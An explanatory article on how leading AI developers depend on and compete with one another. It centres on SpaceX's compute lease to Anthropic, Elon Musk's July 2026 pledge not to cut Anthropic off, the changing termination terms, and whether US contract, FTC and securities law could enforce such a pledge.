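# How leading AI developers treat their rivals: competition, public pledges and binding constraints

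## Who are the leading AI developers, and how do rivals come to depend on each other?

The companies that build the most capable AI models compete for the same customers. Several of them also rent computers from their competitors, sell their models through them and accept their investment. One company can therefore hurt another by withholding something the other has come to need, even without making a better product. Company leaders sometimes publicly promise not to do this. How much such a promise matters depends first on what each company needs from the others.

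### The developers and the layers of the industry

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. As of December 2026, the best-known American ones are Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (the GPT models and the chatbot ChatGPT), Google (Gemini), Meta (Muse) and SpaceX (Grok). SpaceX, a rocket company, joined the list in February 2026 when it absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which is now its AI unit, SpaceXAI. Amazon and Microsoft also train models, but they matter to the other developers mainly as suppliers. In China, Alibaba and Moonshot are close behind.

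The ranking of the leading AI developers changes often. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days of each other in November (TecAdmin, *November 2026 AI Models*, 2026). Which of them leads depends on the test. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on one widely used index (PYMNTS, *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*), while Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own benchmark of commercially valuable work. In August, SpaceX was two points behind the leader on the index Claude later topped (Artificial Analysis, *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier*, 2026). By November, the head of its AI division was telling staff that they were falling behind Anthropic.

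Developers also earn much of their revenue during this short lead. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A supplier that delayed a rival's training run by a few months could therefore seriously harm that rival.

The AI industry can be divided into four layers, with chips at the bottom, followed by data centres, models and applications. Nvidia is the dominant chip designer, and a single manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of the world's most advanced chips. Fortune's *Anthropic plows toward an IPO* (2025) describes how Amazon, Google and Microsoft also design their own chips, partly to reduce their reliance on Nvidia. Data centres house the chips and supply them with power. People in the field call chips, data centres and power together "compute". Models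 run on compute, and applications such as chatbots and coding assistants use the models. Many application companies train no model of their own and pay for API access, which lets their software send requests to a developer's model and use the answers.

Google works in all four layers. Anthropic makes models and applications but rents most of the infrastructure beneath them. The companies with the most infrastructure to rent out often train models themselves.

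### Who supplies, owns and competes with whom

The best evidence on these ties is Anthropic's registration statement, or S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. False statements in it carry legal liability. Anthropic amended the document several times before its shares began trading on 19 November 2026. OpenAI does not plan to list before 2027 (Mascarenhas and Lipschultz, *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*), so its dependence on suppliers is harder to trace. Parekh's *AI* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute commitments at about $750 billion.

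Anthropic's amended S-1 of 10 November lists $900.9 billion in spending commitments, almost all for compute and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Of the total, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027 and about half before the end of 2030, with some payments running to 2045. For comparison, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion.

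The total includes spending that may not happen and leaves out other possible payments. According to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026), about $213.8 billion of the slightly lower figure that Anthropic gave on 2 November was subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and regulatory approval. That figure also excluded a further $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments under deals with no fixed price, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*.

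Four of the suppliers are also competitors. The spending figures in the table come from IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B*, the contract dates from Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026), and the shareholdings from Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026).

| Supplier | What Anthropic has agreed to spend | Other ties to Anthropic | Competing models |
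|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3bn, April 2026 to July 2033 | Owns 13.4%; resells Claude | Gemini |
| Amazon | At least $110bn, May 2026 to April 2036 | Owns 14.6%; resells Claude | Nova |
| Microsoft | At least $47.2bn, November 2026 to June 2033 | Owns shares; resells Claude | Anthropic's filing names it as a competitor |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5bn, May 2026 to 2029 | Reportedly earns about a third of its revenue from Anthropic | Grok |

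If Anthropic spends up to the SpaceX ceiling, these four companies will receive at least $399 billion from it, equal to about 44% of the total commitments. Most of the other large suppliers do not sell rival models. Broadcom, the biggest of them, leases Anthropic $161.2 billion of equipment built around Google's chips.

Amazon's and Google's shareholdings in Anthropic give them little formal power. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners", and all of the two companies' shares belong to this class. Any leverage they have over Anthropic comes from what they supply to it and the sales they bring in. Cloud marketplaces, where businesses buy Claude through their Amazon, Google or Microsoft accounts, accounted for about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

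Google supplies Anthropic and rents from SpaceX. IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'* gives the contractual rental fee as $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, subject to delivery, though the *New York Times* put the payment nearer $800 million. Microsoft, which first invested in OpenAI in 2019, bought shares in Anthropic's November offering.

### Why competitors trade with each other

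Compute is scarce, and running short of it is expensive. In the third quarter of 2026, demand for Claude exceeded Anthropic's contracted capacity, so the company bought $5 billion of short-term compute at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, that purchase turned a $974 million operating profit in one quarter into a loss in the next. New supply is slow to arrive. Anthropic's prospectus describes efforts to build advanced chip factories outside Taiwan as still in their early stages, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A developer that needs several hundred thousand chips this year therefore has to turn to companies that already own them, and many of those companies bought the chips to train their own models.

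SpaceX shows why such an owner might sell. Its Colossus data centre in Memphis reportedly ran at less than half its capacity during 2025. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that mismatched chips and slow connections made it hard to link the site with the company's other data centres. Idle chips age without earning anything, so refusing Anthropic would have cost SpaceX the rent. It would have held Claude back only to the extent that Anthropic couldn't find chips elsewhere. SpaceX's finance chief told investors in October that new capacity was paying for itself in less than a year.

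In its prospectus, SpaceX describes the deal with Anthropic as a way to earn money from unused compute, but admits that it must now weigh training its next Grok model against Anthropic's needs, as Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois* reports. In August, Musk renamed an internal group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete".

In a funding announcement published by the Singaporean investor GIC, Anthropic said these deals would let it add compute reliably at the pace its customers need. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such partnerships when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, thinks the cloud companies' stakes create the deep conflicts of interest that regulators had worried about. Anthropic partly agrees in its prospectus, where it warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are its investors, customers, distributors and competitors all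 at once, and that the resulting conflicts are hard to foresee or reduce.

Owning part of a rival should give a supplier some incentive to treat it better, but the incentive is weak. At the offering price, Google's shares in Anthropic were worth about $147 billion, so Google would lose money by wrecking the company. But with a 13.4% stake, Google bears only roughly 13 cents of each dollar of value that Anthropic loses, and it keeps all of the profit on any customer who moves from Claude to Gemini. Any further deterrent would have to come from the rent and resale fees that Google would lose.

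### Hold-up and foreclosure

Economists call one of the two dangers here hold-up, which means taking advantage of a partner that can't easily leave, either to get better terms or to harm it. Suppose a baker rents a shop and spends her savings on ovens built into its walls. When the lease comes up for renewal, the landlord doubles the rent, knowing that she would lose the ovens if she moved. His leverage comes from the money she has already spent on the shop, so he doesn't need to be a rival baker to do this.

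Foreclosure means denying or degrading a supply that competitors need, so that they compete less well. For example, the only flour mill in a district might open a bakery, then stop selling flour to other bakers or sell them its worst flour. The mill's owner would give up some flour sales in the hope of earning more on bread. A supplier usually has this motive only if it competes with its customers, or owns part of a company that does.

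Anthropic describes both dangers in its filing. Its cloud suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs", a phrase quoted in Forlini (2026), *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, and could learn things about Anthropic's operations that help them compete. They could also favour their own models in pricing, placement or integration, a risk highlighted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. These passages are risk factors, where a company has good legal reason to list whatever might go wrong, so they are not evidence that Amazon, Google or Microsoft has done any of it.

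Anthropic would also find it hard to leave its cloud suppliers. It owes the three cloud companies minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity, while its own customers can leave at any time. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) examines this mismatch. To spread the risk, Anthropic has worked for years on software that shifts work between Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips. Through a programme called Anthropic Direct, it has also begun leasing chips and placing them in data centres that partners run for it.

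A supplier can also come to depend on a rival that buys from it. An unnamed customer provided 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, and Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* reports that Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic. From early 2027, either company can cancel their agreement on 90 days' notice, so each could threaten the other with a painful disruption.

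### The ways one company can hurt another

Most ways a developer or supplier can harm a rival have an ordinary form and a form that people commonly call unfair.

- Ending supply. A supplier that lets a contract expire, or gives the notice that the contract allows, is doing ordinary business, and US law leaves most companies free to choose their customers. Complaints of unfairness begin when the supplier is very hard to replace and cuts off a rival in order to weaken it.
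- Slowing supply. Anyone who sells a scarce good has to decide who waits. Making only the rival wait, or breaking a delivery promise to do so, is foreclosure by degrees, and it is hard to prove because real data centres do run late.
- Raising the price. In a shortage everybody pays more. A rise aimed at one locked-in customer is hold-up.
- Refusing access to a model. A developer may normally decline to sell to a competitor. The refusal is more contentious when an application company has built its product on the model and loses access at short notice.
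- Suing. A company with a real claim is entitled to bring it. A baseless suit, filed to drain a rival's time and money, is an abuse of the courts.
- Hiring away staff. This is ordinary competition, and rivals who agree among themselves to stop doing it risk breaking antitrust law. It becomes unfair, and usually unlawful, when the recruit brings the old employer's trade secrets along.
- Attacking the rival in public. Harsh opinion is normal. Musk called Claude's behaviour "misanthropic and evil" in February 2026, as IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* recounts, and by May SpaceX was renting Anthropic a data centre. False statements of fact that damage a business are another matter and can lead to a claim for defamation.

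Conduct can be unfair without being unlawful. A supplier may have every right under its contract to cancel at the worst possible moment for a rival, even if most onlookers would think it shabby. A weaker company therefore looks for some assurance in advance.

A non-retaliation pledge is a company's public promise not to use its power over a competitor to harm that competitor. Whether the company keeps the promise depends largely on its own will and its concern for its reputation. An enforceable constraint is a contract term, law, court order or regulator's condition that an outside body can make the company obey, even if the company changes its mind.

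## What did SpaceX's chief promise Anthropic, and what do the contracts say?

In July 2026 Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, publicly promised never to cut Anthropic off from SpaceX's computers in a way that hurt it badly. The companies' contracts let either company end the supply on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Both the promise and the contracts developed over several months, and Musk's posts did not always match what SpaceX told the US securities regulator, the SEC.

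### The Colossus 1 lease

Musk published his "misanthropic and evil" post on SpaceX's social network, X, on 12 February, after Anthropic raised $30 billion from investors. Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Chief Elon Musk Says Anthropic Is 'Clear AI Leader'* reports that he also accused the Claude models of bias against white and Asian people, heterosexuals and men.

On 6 May the two companies announced that Anthropic would rent all of Colossus 1, SpaceX's older data centre in Memphis, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Anthropic badly needed the chips and had been limiting how much its customers could use Claude at busy times. According to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that day that revenue and usage had been growing at a rate of 80 times a year, when the company had planned for ten. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal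 With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026) noted that the companies did not disclose the price or length of the lease.

Musk explained his change of heart in posts on X, quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. He now thought Claude would "probably be good" so long as Anthropic's people examined themselves critically. He also pointed out that SpaceXAI had already moved its own training to a newer site, Colossus 2. So at first SpaceX was renting out chips it no longer needed for training Grok.

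He then wrote that SpaceX could take its computers back if Anthropic's AI acted in ways that "harm humanity". Fortune (2026) pointed out that the formal press release contained no such clause. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which later described the deal to investors, doesn't mention one either. The contracts could still contain one, because SpaceX has not filed them.

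SpaceX would have little need for a harm clause, since the published terms let either company leave on notice without giving a reason. The clause would matter only if it let SpaceX act sooner than the ordinary exit right does. Musk did not say who would decide whether Claude had harmed humanity. He had called it evil less than three months earlier, so Anthropic would have good reason to ask.

### How long is the lease?

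SpaceX first published terms on 20 May, in the S-1 for its share offering. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June while the chips came into service. Bloomberg reported the total in *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). But the same passage of the S-1, which the software developer Willison (2026) quoted that day, allowed either company to end the agreements on 90 days' notice and mentioned no minimum period. Cape Fear Advisors calculated in *SpaceX, Adding It Up* that, on those terms, neither company could hold the other to more than about $3.8 billion of the $45 billion.

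On 28 May Musk gave a different account, describing the deal on X as "a 180 day lease with 90 day notice mutual cancellation thereafter". He said SpaceX had asked for the short term because it might need the chips back if compute became "super tight". Anthropic would then get a "reasonable off-ramp", as quoted in Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Warns SpaceX Could Pull Back Anthropic's $45B AI Compute Deal*. On 1 June he added that SpaceX might renew the lease at a lower, equal or higher price, or let it end, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*.

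Investors and commentators quickly noticed that these details were missing from the prospectus, as Campbell recounts in *Elon Musk's Very Loud IPO Quiet Period*. On 1 June SpaceX amended the prospectus, keeping the 90 days' notice but adding an initial three-month period before it.

The table shows how the terms have changed. The May and June dates assume the companies signed on 3 May, the date Cape Fear Advisors gives.

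| Source of the terms | Monthly fee | First date for giving notice | Earliest end of supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's S-1, 20 May | $1.25bn | Any time | 90 days after notice |
| Musk's post, 28 May, read literally | None given | About 30 October 2026 | Late January 2027 |
| SpaceX's amended S-1, 1 June | $1.25bn | Early August 2026 | Early November 2026 |
| Anthropic's S-1, 26 October | About $3.1bn at full delivery | January and March 2027, for two sets of terms | Between April and the end of June 2027 |

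Musk's 180 days may refer to the shortest lease possible under the amended S-1, since three months plus 90 days' notice comes to about 180 days. But he wrote that the notice period came "thereafter", which would give Anthropic roughly another three months. Neither company filed a clarification. The amended S-1 is the safer guide, since SpaceX is legally liable for false statements in it.

The "reasonable off-ramp" is even vaguer, because Musk didn't say how long it would be. The only notice period in either company's filings is 90 days. In November Musk said that SpaceX could bring a new data centre online in eight or nine months and that competitors took about two and a half years, according to Teslarati's *Google wants more of SpaceX, reveals Elon Musk*. Even at SpaceX's claimed speed, a customer with 90 days' notice couldn't build a replacement in time. Anthropic would have to find already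 installed chips to rent from somebody else.

### The July pledge

On 8 July SpaceX released a new model, Grok 4.5. The next day an X user claimed that SpaceX could now compete with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and suggested that Musk could cripple Anthropic by ending its lease. Musk replied that he had been "clearly wrong about Anthropic" and called it the current leader in AI. He wrote that he "would never cut them off in a way that hurt them badly", adding "even as a competitor" and "That's not my style". The exchange appears in Outlook Business' *Elon Musk Admits He Was 'Wrong' About Anthropic*, and Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026) reported it the same day.

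Musk's pledge not to retaliate is fairly narrow. He ruled out cutting Anthropic off in a way that would hurt it badly, but left himself free to make a cut-off that he considered only moderately harmful, and he named nobody else to judge the harm. The pledge also doesn't cover late deliveries or a steep price at renewal, and he had said openly five weeks earlier that the price might rise.

The phrase "even as a competitor" rules out the motive that the X user had suggested, which was to weaken Anthropic for Grok's benefit. It does not rule out the two reasons Musk had already given for taking the chips back, harm to humanity and a shortage of compute. A shortage is much more likely than the other, and it is also when Anthropic would find it hardest to replace the chips. SpaceX could therefore do Anthropic as much damage by taking them back for a real business need as by doing so out of spite.

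On a more generous reading, Musk meant that SpaceX would give Anthropic enough time to move if SpaceX ever needed the chips itself. That would fit his talk in May of an off-ramp. Such a promise would help Anthropic a good deal if "enough time" meant a year, but 90 days would add very little because that is already in the contract.

Musk cited his record in support of the pledge. Tesla, his car company, opened its patents to others and let rival carmakers use its charging network. He wrote that SpaceX launches competitors' satellites without raising the price or imposing unfair terms. The launches are the closest match to the Anthropic lease, because in both cases SpaceX sells a rival something the rival would struggle to buy elsewhere, and they count in Musk's favour if his account is right. The charging network is weaker evidence, because Tesla gives up little when another maker's car uses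 a charger, while a chip running Claude can't train Grok at the same time.

Musk wrote "I" in his post, but SpaceX is the party to the contracts. For now the difference is small. SpaceX told investors before its June listing that Musk would hold most of the votes and could choose a majority of the board, so his intentions largely determine what the company does. A successor might have different intentions, and whether a court would hold SpaceX to such a post is a separate question.

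### The letter to the regulator

Five weeks before the pledge, SpaceX had described the same exit right to the SEC in a very different tone. On 29 May, SEC staff asked what consideration SpaceX had given to filing its Anthropic agreement. A company doesn't normally have to file contracts made in the ordinary course of business, but it must file any contract on which its business substantially depends.

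SpaceX replied on 1 June, in a letter from its lawyers, that it did not depend on Anthropic in this sense. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes the letter. SpaceX argued that if the agreements ended, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or used for its own models. It said that either company could leave "without adverse contractual consequences", and that this flexibility was one reason it had negotiated the right to terminate.

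The SEC released the correspondence on 13 July (Usvyatsky and McKenna, 2026, *Post-mortem*), so people who read the pledge on 9 July could not yet compare it with the letter.

Musk's July pledge and the contract do not strictly contradict each other, since a company can bargain for a right and still intend to use it with restraint. But Musk left out that SpaceX wanted the freedom to take its chips back, obtained it, and relied on it in front of a regulator. The pledge gave up none of SpaceX's rights under the contract. SpaceX could have made the pledge firm by offering Anthropic a longer notice period in writing.

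Because SpaceX treats the agreements as ordinary business, it has not filed them, so outsiders have to rely on each company's summary. Anthropic revealed how much the deal had grown, while SpaceX's summaries have become less specific. In August SpaceX told investors, without naming Anthropic, that its cloud contracts generally allow 90 days' notice after an initial period of "a number of months". By the end of October no SpaceX filing since the June prospectus had named Anthropic, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

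### The October terms

Anthropic disclosed in its S-1 of 26 October that it had signed and amended several agreements with SpaceX between May and October. Together they account for the $120.5 billion ceiling and run into 2029. The fee would reach about $3.1 billion a month, nearly two and a half times the June fee, once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. Without a chip count for the new figure, outsiders can't tell how much of the increase comes from a higher price and how much from more compute.

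The agreements also have new minimum periods. Some end in January 2027 and the others in March 2027, after which either company can cancel with 90 days' written notice. The published terms do not give the exact days, so the earliest exits are ranges:

- Where the minimum period ends in January, a notice sent as soon as it expires would take effect between 1 April and 1 May 2027.
- Where it ends in March, the corresponding range is 30 May to 29 June 2027.

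Cape Fear Advisors uses the early end of each range, while Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) uses the late end. An amended version of Anthropic's S-1, filed on 10 November, kept the same conditions.

At $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would pay at most about $22 billion from the start of December 2026 to the end of June 2027, less than a fifth of the headline $120.5 billion. The rest depends on both companies choosing to continue the deal.

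Anthropic's contract with SpaceX is easier for either side to end than its contracts with other large suppliers. Those with Google, Amazon and Microsoft mostly cannot be cancelled unless one party commits a serious breach and fails to correct it, according to an analysis by the trade publication Data Center Dynamics, reported by Infobae.

Still, the October terms protect Anthropic better than the July pledge did. Under the June terms, SpaceX could have given notice in August and taken back its chips in early November. The new minimum periods delay that date by at least five months, and Anthropic could ask a court to enforce them. Once they expire, Anthropic will have only the 90 days' notice, Musk's promise and whatever commercial reasons SpaceX has to keep a large customer.

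### Who could hurt whom?

Those commercial reasons are substantial. In the third quarter of 2026, the customer that Bloomberg identified as Anthropic paid SpaceX about $1.68 billion a month, roughly a third of SpaceX's $14.6 billion revenue for the quarter. The monthly figure lies between the June fee and the full October fee, as expected while deliveries are still growing. If that identification is right, Anthropic has overtaken the US government as SpaceX's largest customer, according to *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026).

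The table compares the payments with each company's third-quarter revenue, which was $17 billion for Anthropic. It assumes that Bloomberg identified the customer correctly.

| Payment from Anthropic to SpaceX | Share of Anthropic's revenue | Share of SpaceX's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2026, about $1.68bn a month | 30% | 34.5% |
| Full October fee of $3.1bn a month, against third-quarter revenue | 55% | 64% |

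The second row overstates the burden because both companies are growing fast. Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% between the second and third quarters. If it rose as much again in the fourth, the full fee would equal about 37% of fourth-quarter revenue. Kutgun Maral, an analyst at Evercore ISI, put the fee at 25% to 28% of SpaceX's forecast revenue of $33 billion to $37 billion for the first quarter of 2027, according to *SpaceX-Aktie vor Mega-Rally*.

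A break would harm each company differently, which revenue shares don't capture. If SpaceX gave notice at the first opportunity, Anthropic would stop paying the fee, and with $131.7 billion in liquid funds it could afford to rent elsewhere. But it would have difficulty finding the chips, since it was already short of compute in the third quarter.

Anthropic's position should improve during 2027. The chip company AMD has agreed to supply it with up to two gigawatts of capacity, with the first gigawatt due in the first half of the year. That gigawatt would be more than three times the size of Colossus 1. TeraWulf, a data centre company, should add about 400 megawatts late in the year. In July, Cape Fear Advisors judged that Anthropic was captive for 2026 and that the SpaceX lease would be the first supply it dropped once its other capacity arrived. But new data centres often open late, and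 a cut-off in spring would come before most of this capacity was ready.

If Anthropic ended the lease, SpaceX would keep the chips but lose the rent, which made up about two thirds of its AI division's $7.56 billion revenue in the third quarter. In the first quarter, before the lease, the division had revenue of $818 million and an operating loss of nearly $2.5 billion. SpaceX has also been borrowing to buy chips, according to Musk and Tesla Mag's *120,5 milliards de dollars*, and it would still owe that money if Anthropic left.

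SpaceX's losses would depend on how quickly it found other tenants. In June it told the SEC that finding them would be easy, but the evidence from November is mixed. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, reported that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips. SpaceX was offering them to new customers for early 2027 at around $5 per chip per hour, below a recent market price of $6.53, as Sen reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*. SpaceX had also cut its prices for small groups of newer chips by 20% to 35%. Musk replied that only small rentals were getting cheaper and that prices for large connected blocks of chips were rising.

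The H200 report describes a modest reduction. At $5 an hour each, 50,000 chips would bring in about $180 million a month, or 6% of the full October fee. Finding a new tenant for a cluster of that size is little evidence of how easily SpaceX could replace Anthropic altogether.

SpaceX probably has more bargaining power until Anthropic's new capacity is running. If the deal ended, SpaceX would lose a lot of money but could recover some of it by renting to others, while Anthropic might not find enough chips at any price. The advantage should shift towards Anthropic during 2027, particularly if SpaceX's building plans leave it with more capacity to fill. SpaceX had 1.7 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of September and plans to add roughly 10 more in 2027.

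### Would SpaceX gain from a cut-off?

The power to hurt a rival gives SpaceX a motive for foreclosure only if Grok would also win enough business to make up for the lost rent. SpaceX's recent decisions suggest that it does not expect this. It closed its AI companions project in September. In November it disbanded the 60-person team behind Grok Imagine, its image and video generator, although the product continues, IBTimes UK reports. Musk told engineers that revenue per chip mattered more than scores on AI tests. He also warned that wasting chips was a firing offence, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*.

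These choices leave SpaceX with fewer uses of its own for the chips and make it more reliant on the rent, so Musk's pledge is easier to keep than it was in July. If he keeps it, that will be weak evidence of his restraint, because SpaceX would have kept such a large customer anyway.

SpaceX is still developing its own AI. It moved some engineers from another project to work on Grok's core abilities, and its purchase of Cursor, which makes coding software, takes it further into a market where Claude is strong. SpaceX told investors in its amended S-1 that the lease allowed it to move the chips back to its own projects. It would be more tempted to do this if a future Grok model looked likely to overtake Claude, and that would be the first serious test of the pledge.

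SpaceX has much the same exit right in its lease to Google as in its deal with Anthropic, so the right is poor evidence that SpaceX was targeting Anthropic in particular. SpaceX and Google signed their lease on 5 June. The monthly fee of $920 million covers about 110,000 Nvidia chips. Either side can leave on 90 days' notice after 31 December 2026, according to Daily Pakistan's *Google, Anthropic commit Billions to SpaceX as Musk expands AI Empire*, so the earliest such an exit could take effect is around the end of March 2027.

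The prices also suggest that SpaceX was not using its position to overcharge Anthropic. On the June terms, Anthropic was paying about $3,850 per chip per month and Google about $8,360, though the comparison is rough because Anthropic's share included many older chips.

Google got one protection against late delivery that is missing from SpaceX's description of the Anthropic deal. SpaceX had to deliver Google's chips by 30 September, and if it was more than a month late, Google could cancel or take fewer chips for a lower fee. Musk's pledge to Anthropic does not cover late delivery either.

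A cut-off would also hurt Google less, because it has its own data centres and chips. Losing the 110,000 chips it rents from SpaceX would be an inconvenience. Its risk is therefore very different from Anthropic's, even though their contracts are nearly identical. In late November Musk said that Google was interested in renting more, though he announced no new agreement. A bigger lease to Google would partly replace Anthropic's rent, so SpaceX would lose less money by cutting Anthropic off.

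Anthropic may well make the next move. On 11 November an X account circulated notes from an analyst meeting at which Anthropic had supposedly said that the SpaceX deal would not continue past mid-2027. Neither company confirmed the notes. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite. A week later, at a *New York Times* conference, he said that Anthropic was very likely to keep renting and might want another 10 gigawatts. The first minimum period ends in January, when either company can give notice without explanation.

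## Is a public promise not to harm a competitor legally binding?

A public promise not to harm a competitor usually isn't legally binding. Under US law, a company has little chance of enforcing a rival chief executive's post promising not to hurt it, and Anthropic probably couldn't enforce Musk's July pledge to it by any legal route. A more precise promise would be easier to enforce by some of those routes. Investors and regulators can also sometimes act when the rival can't.

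### Contract

A contract needs an offer, an acceptance and an exchange, in which each side gives or promises the other something in return. Courts don't normally enforce a promise made without such an exchange. Musk made his pledge in a reply to a stranger on X, and he neither asked for nor received anything from Anthropic in return. Anthropic's rent doesn't count, because the company already owed it under agreements signed before the pledge.

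Musk's authority to speak for SpaceX is a smaller problem, because a chief executive can ordinarily make commitments about the company's business. SpaceX would struggle to argue that a customer should have known he lacked that authority.

The written agreements are a bigger obstacle. Commercial contracts usually say that only a signed document can change them, and a post on X would probably not qualify. Under the parol evidence rule, US courts generally won't let companies that put their whole agreement into a signed document contradict it with an earlier outside statement. That rule would not exclude Musk's pledge in a dispute over the original agreements, because the pledge came later.

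The companies then kept amending their agreements until October. If an amendment states that it contains the whole agreement, as such documents commonly do, the parol evidence rule excludes the July pledge because it came earlier. SpaceX has not filed the contracts, so outsiders can't check whether any amendment says this.

Anthropic could try two other contract arguments:

- It could say that Musk waived SpaceX's right to cancel. A company can waive a contractual right without being paid for it, but it can usually withdraw the waiver on reasonable notice unless the other side has already relied on it.
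- It could appeal to the duty of good faith that most states read into every contract. Courts rarely let that duty override an express right to terminate, and Texas, where SpaceX has its headquarters, recognises no general duty of this kind.

### Relying on a promise

A doctrine called promissory estoppel can make a promise enforceable even if nothing was given in return for it. The person suing must show that the promise was clear, that they reasonably relied on it and that they suffered a loss as a result. The promisor must also have had reason to expect them to rely on it, and the court must think that only enforcement would avoid injustice.

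Suppose Anthropic turned down chips from another supplier because of the July pledge, and SpaceX then gave notice. Anthropic would have relied on the promise and lost out as a result. It would still have to show that the promise was clear, and Musk did not specify what would hurt Anthropic "badly".

Musk's post of 28 May offers a stronger basis for a legal claim. He wrote "We won't leave them hanging", as quoted by Stocktwits, and promised a reasonable off-ramp. Judges often decide how much notice is reasonable, so a court could give that promise a definite meaning. But he also warned in the post that SpaceX might need the compute back.

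SpaceX would also argue that no well-advised company would have relied on either post. The contract allowed a 90-day exit. Musk had already written that SpaceX "reserves the right to reclaim the compute", as Fortune reported in May. Anthropic tells investors in its registration statement that either company can cancel. These facts would probably defeat the claim.

US courts have been reluctant to treat executives' public assurances as binding, even for people with far less bargaining power than Anthropic. In the 1970s, managers at U.S. Steel told workers in Youngstown, Ohio, that their mills would stay open as long as they were profitable. When the company closed the mills, the workers sued. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 1980, accepting the company's figures showing that the mills had not been profitable.

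In 1993 a Michigan judge ordered General Motors to keep making cars at its Willow Run plant, because the company had spoken of continued employment there while seeking tax relief from the local township. An appeals court reversed the order within months. It found that the statements were typical of companies seeking tax relief and did not amount to a promise.

If Anthropic won, a court could limit the remedy to what fairness required, which might be the cost of moving to another supplier or a few more months of supply. The court would be very unlikely to order SpaceX to keep the lease going until 2029.

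Anthropic might also be able to claim fraud if Musk never meant to keep the promise. It would need evidence of what he intended when he posted, because a later change of mind would not be enough.

### Deceptive statements and the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the policy it has followed since 1983, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something likely to affect their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent to deceive. It has often used this power against companies that broke promises in their privacy policies.

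This law is a poor fit for a pledge to a competitor, because few consumers make decisions based on such a pledge. A business choosing where to rent chips might care how SpaceX treats the companies that rent from it, and so might a business deciding whether to build on Claude. The FTC sometimes protects businesses as well as households, but counting these businesses as misled consumers would stretch the idea.

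The closest FTC precedent involved a promise made to an industry. In 1994 National Semiconductor told a standards body that if its patented networking method became part of a standard, it would license the method to anyone for a one-time fee of $1,000. The industry adopted the standard. A later owner of the patents, Negotiated Data Solutions, demanded much more. In 2008 the FTC voted three to two to charge the company with unfair conduct, and the company agreed to an order holding it to the original offer.

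National Semiconductor's promise was far more precise than Musk's. It specified a price, and the company made it in writing to get its technology adopted. Even so, two of the five commissioners thought the case went too far.

The FTC's usual remedy is an order to stop the conduct, often lasting 20 years. A first offence normally brings no fine, but breaking an order carries penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. In 2019 Facebook paid $5 billion for violating an earlier privacy order. In 2021 the Supreme Court took away the FTC's quickest way of winning refunds.

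Anthropic couldn't sue under the FTC Act, because only the FTC can enforce it. An investigation would probably take much longer than 90 days, so any order would arrive after the chips had gone.

### Statements by a listed company

SpaceX's shares began trading on 12 June, four weeks before the pledge, so US securities law covered what Musk wrote. The main rule, Rule 10b-5, prohibits false or misleading statements that would matter to a reasonable investor. A private claimant must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, that investors relied on it, and that the deception caused them a loss.

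Only people who bought or sold the shares can sue under this rule, although the SEC can bring its own case. Anthropic would have no claim as a customer.

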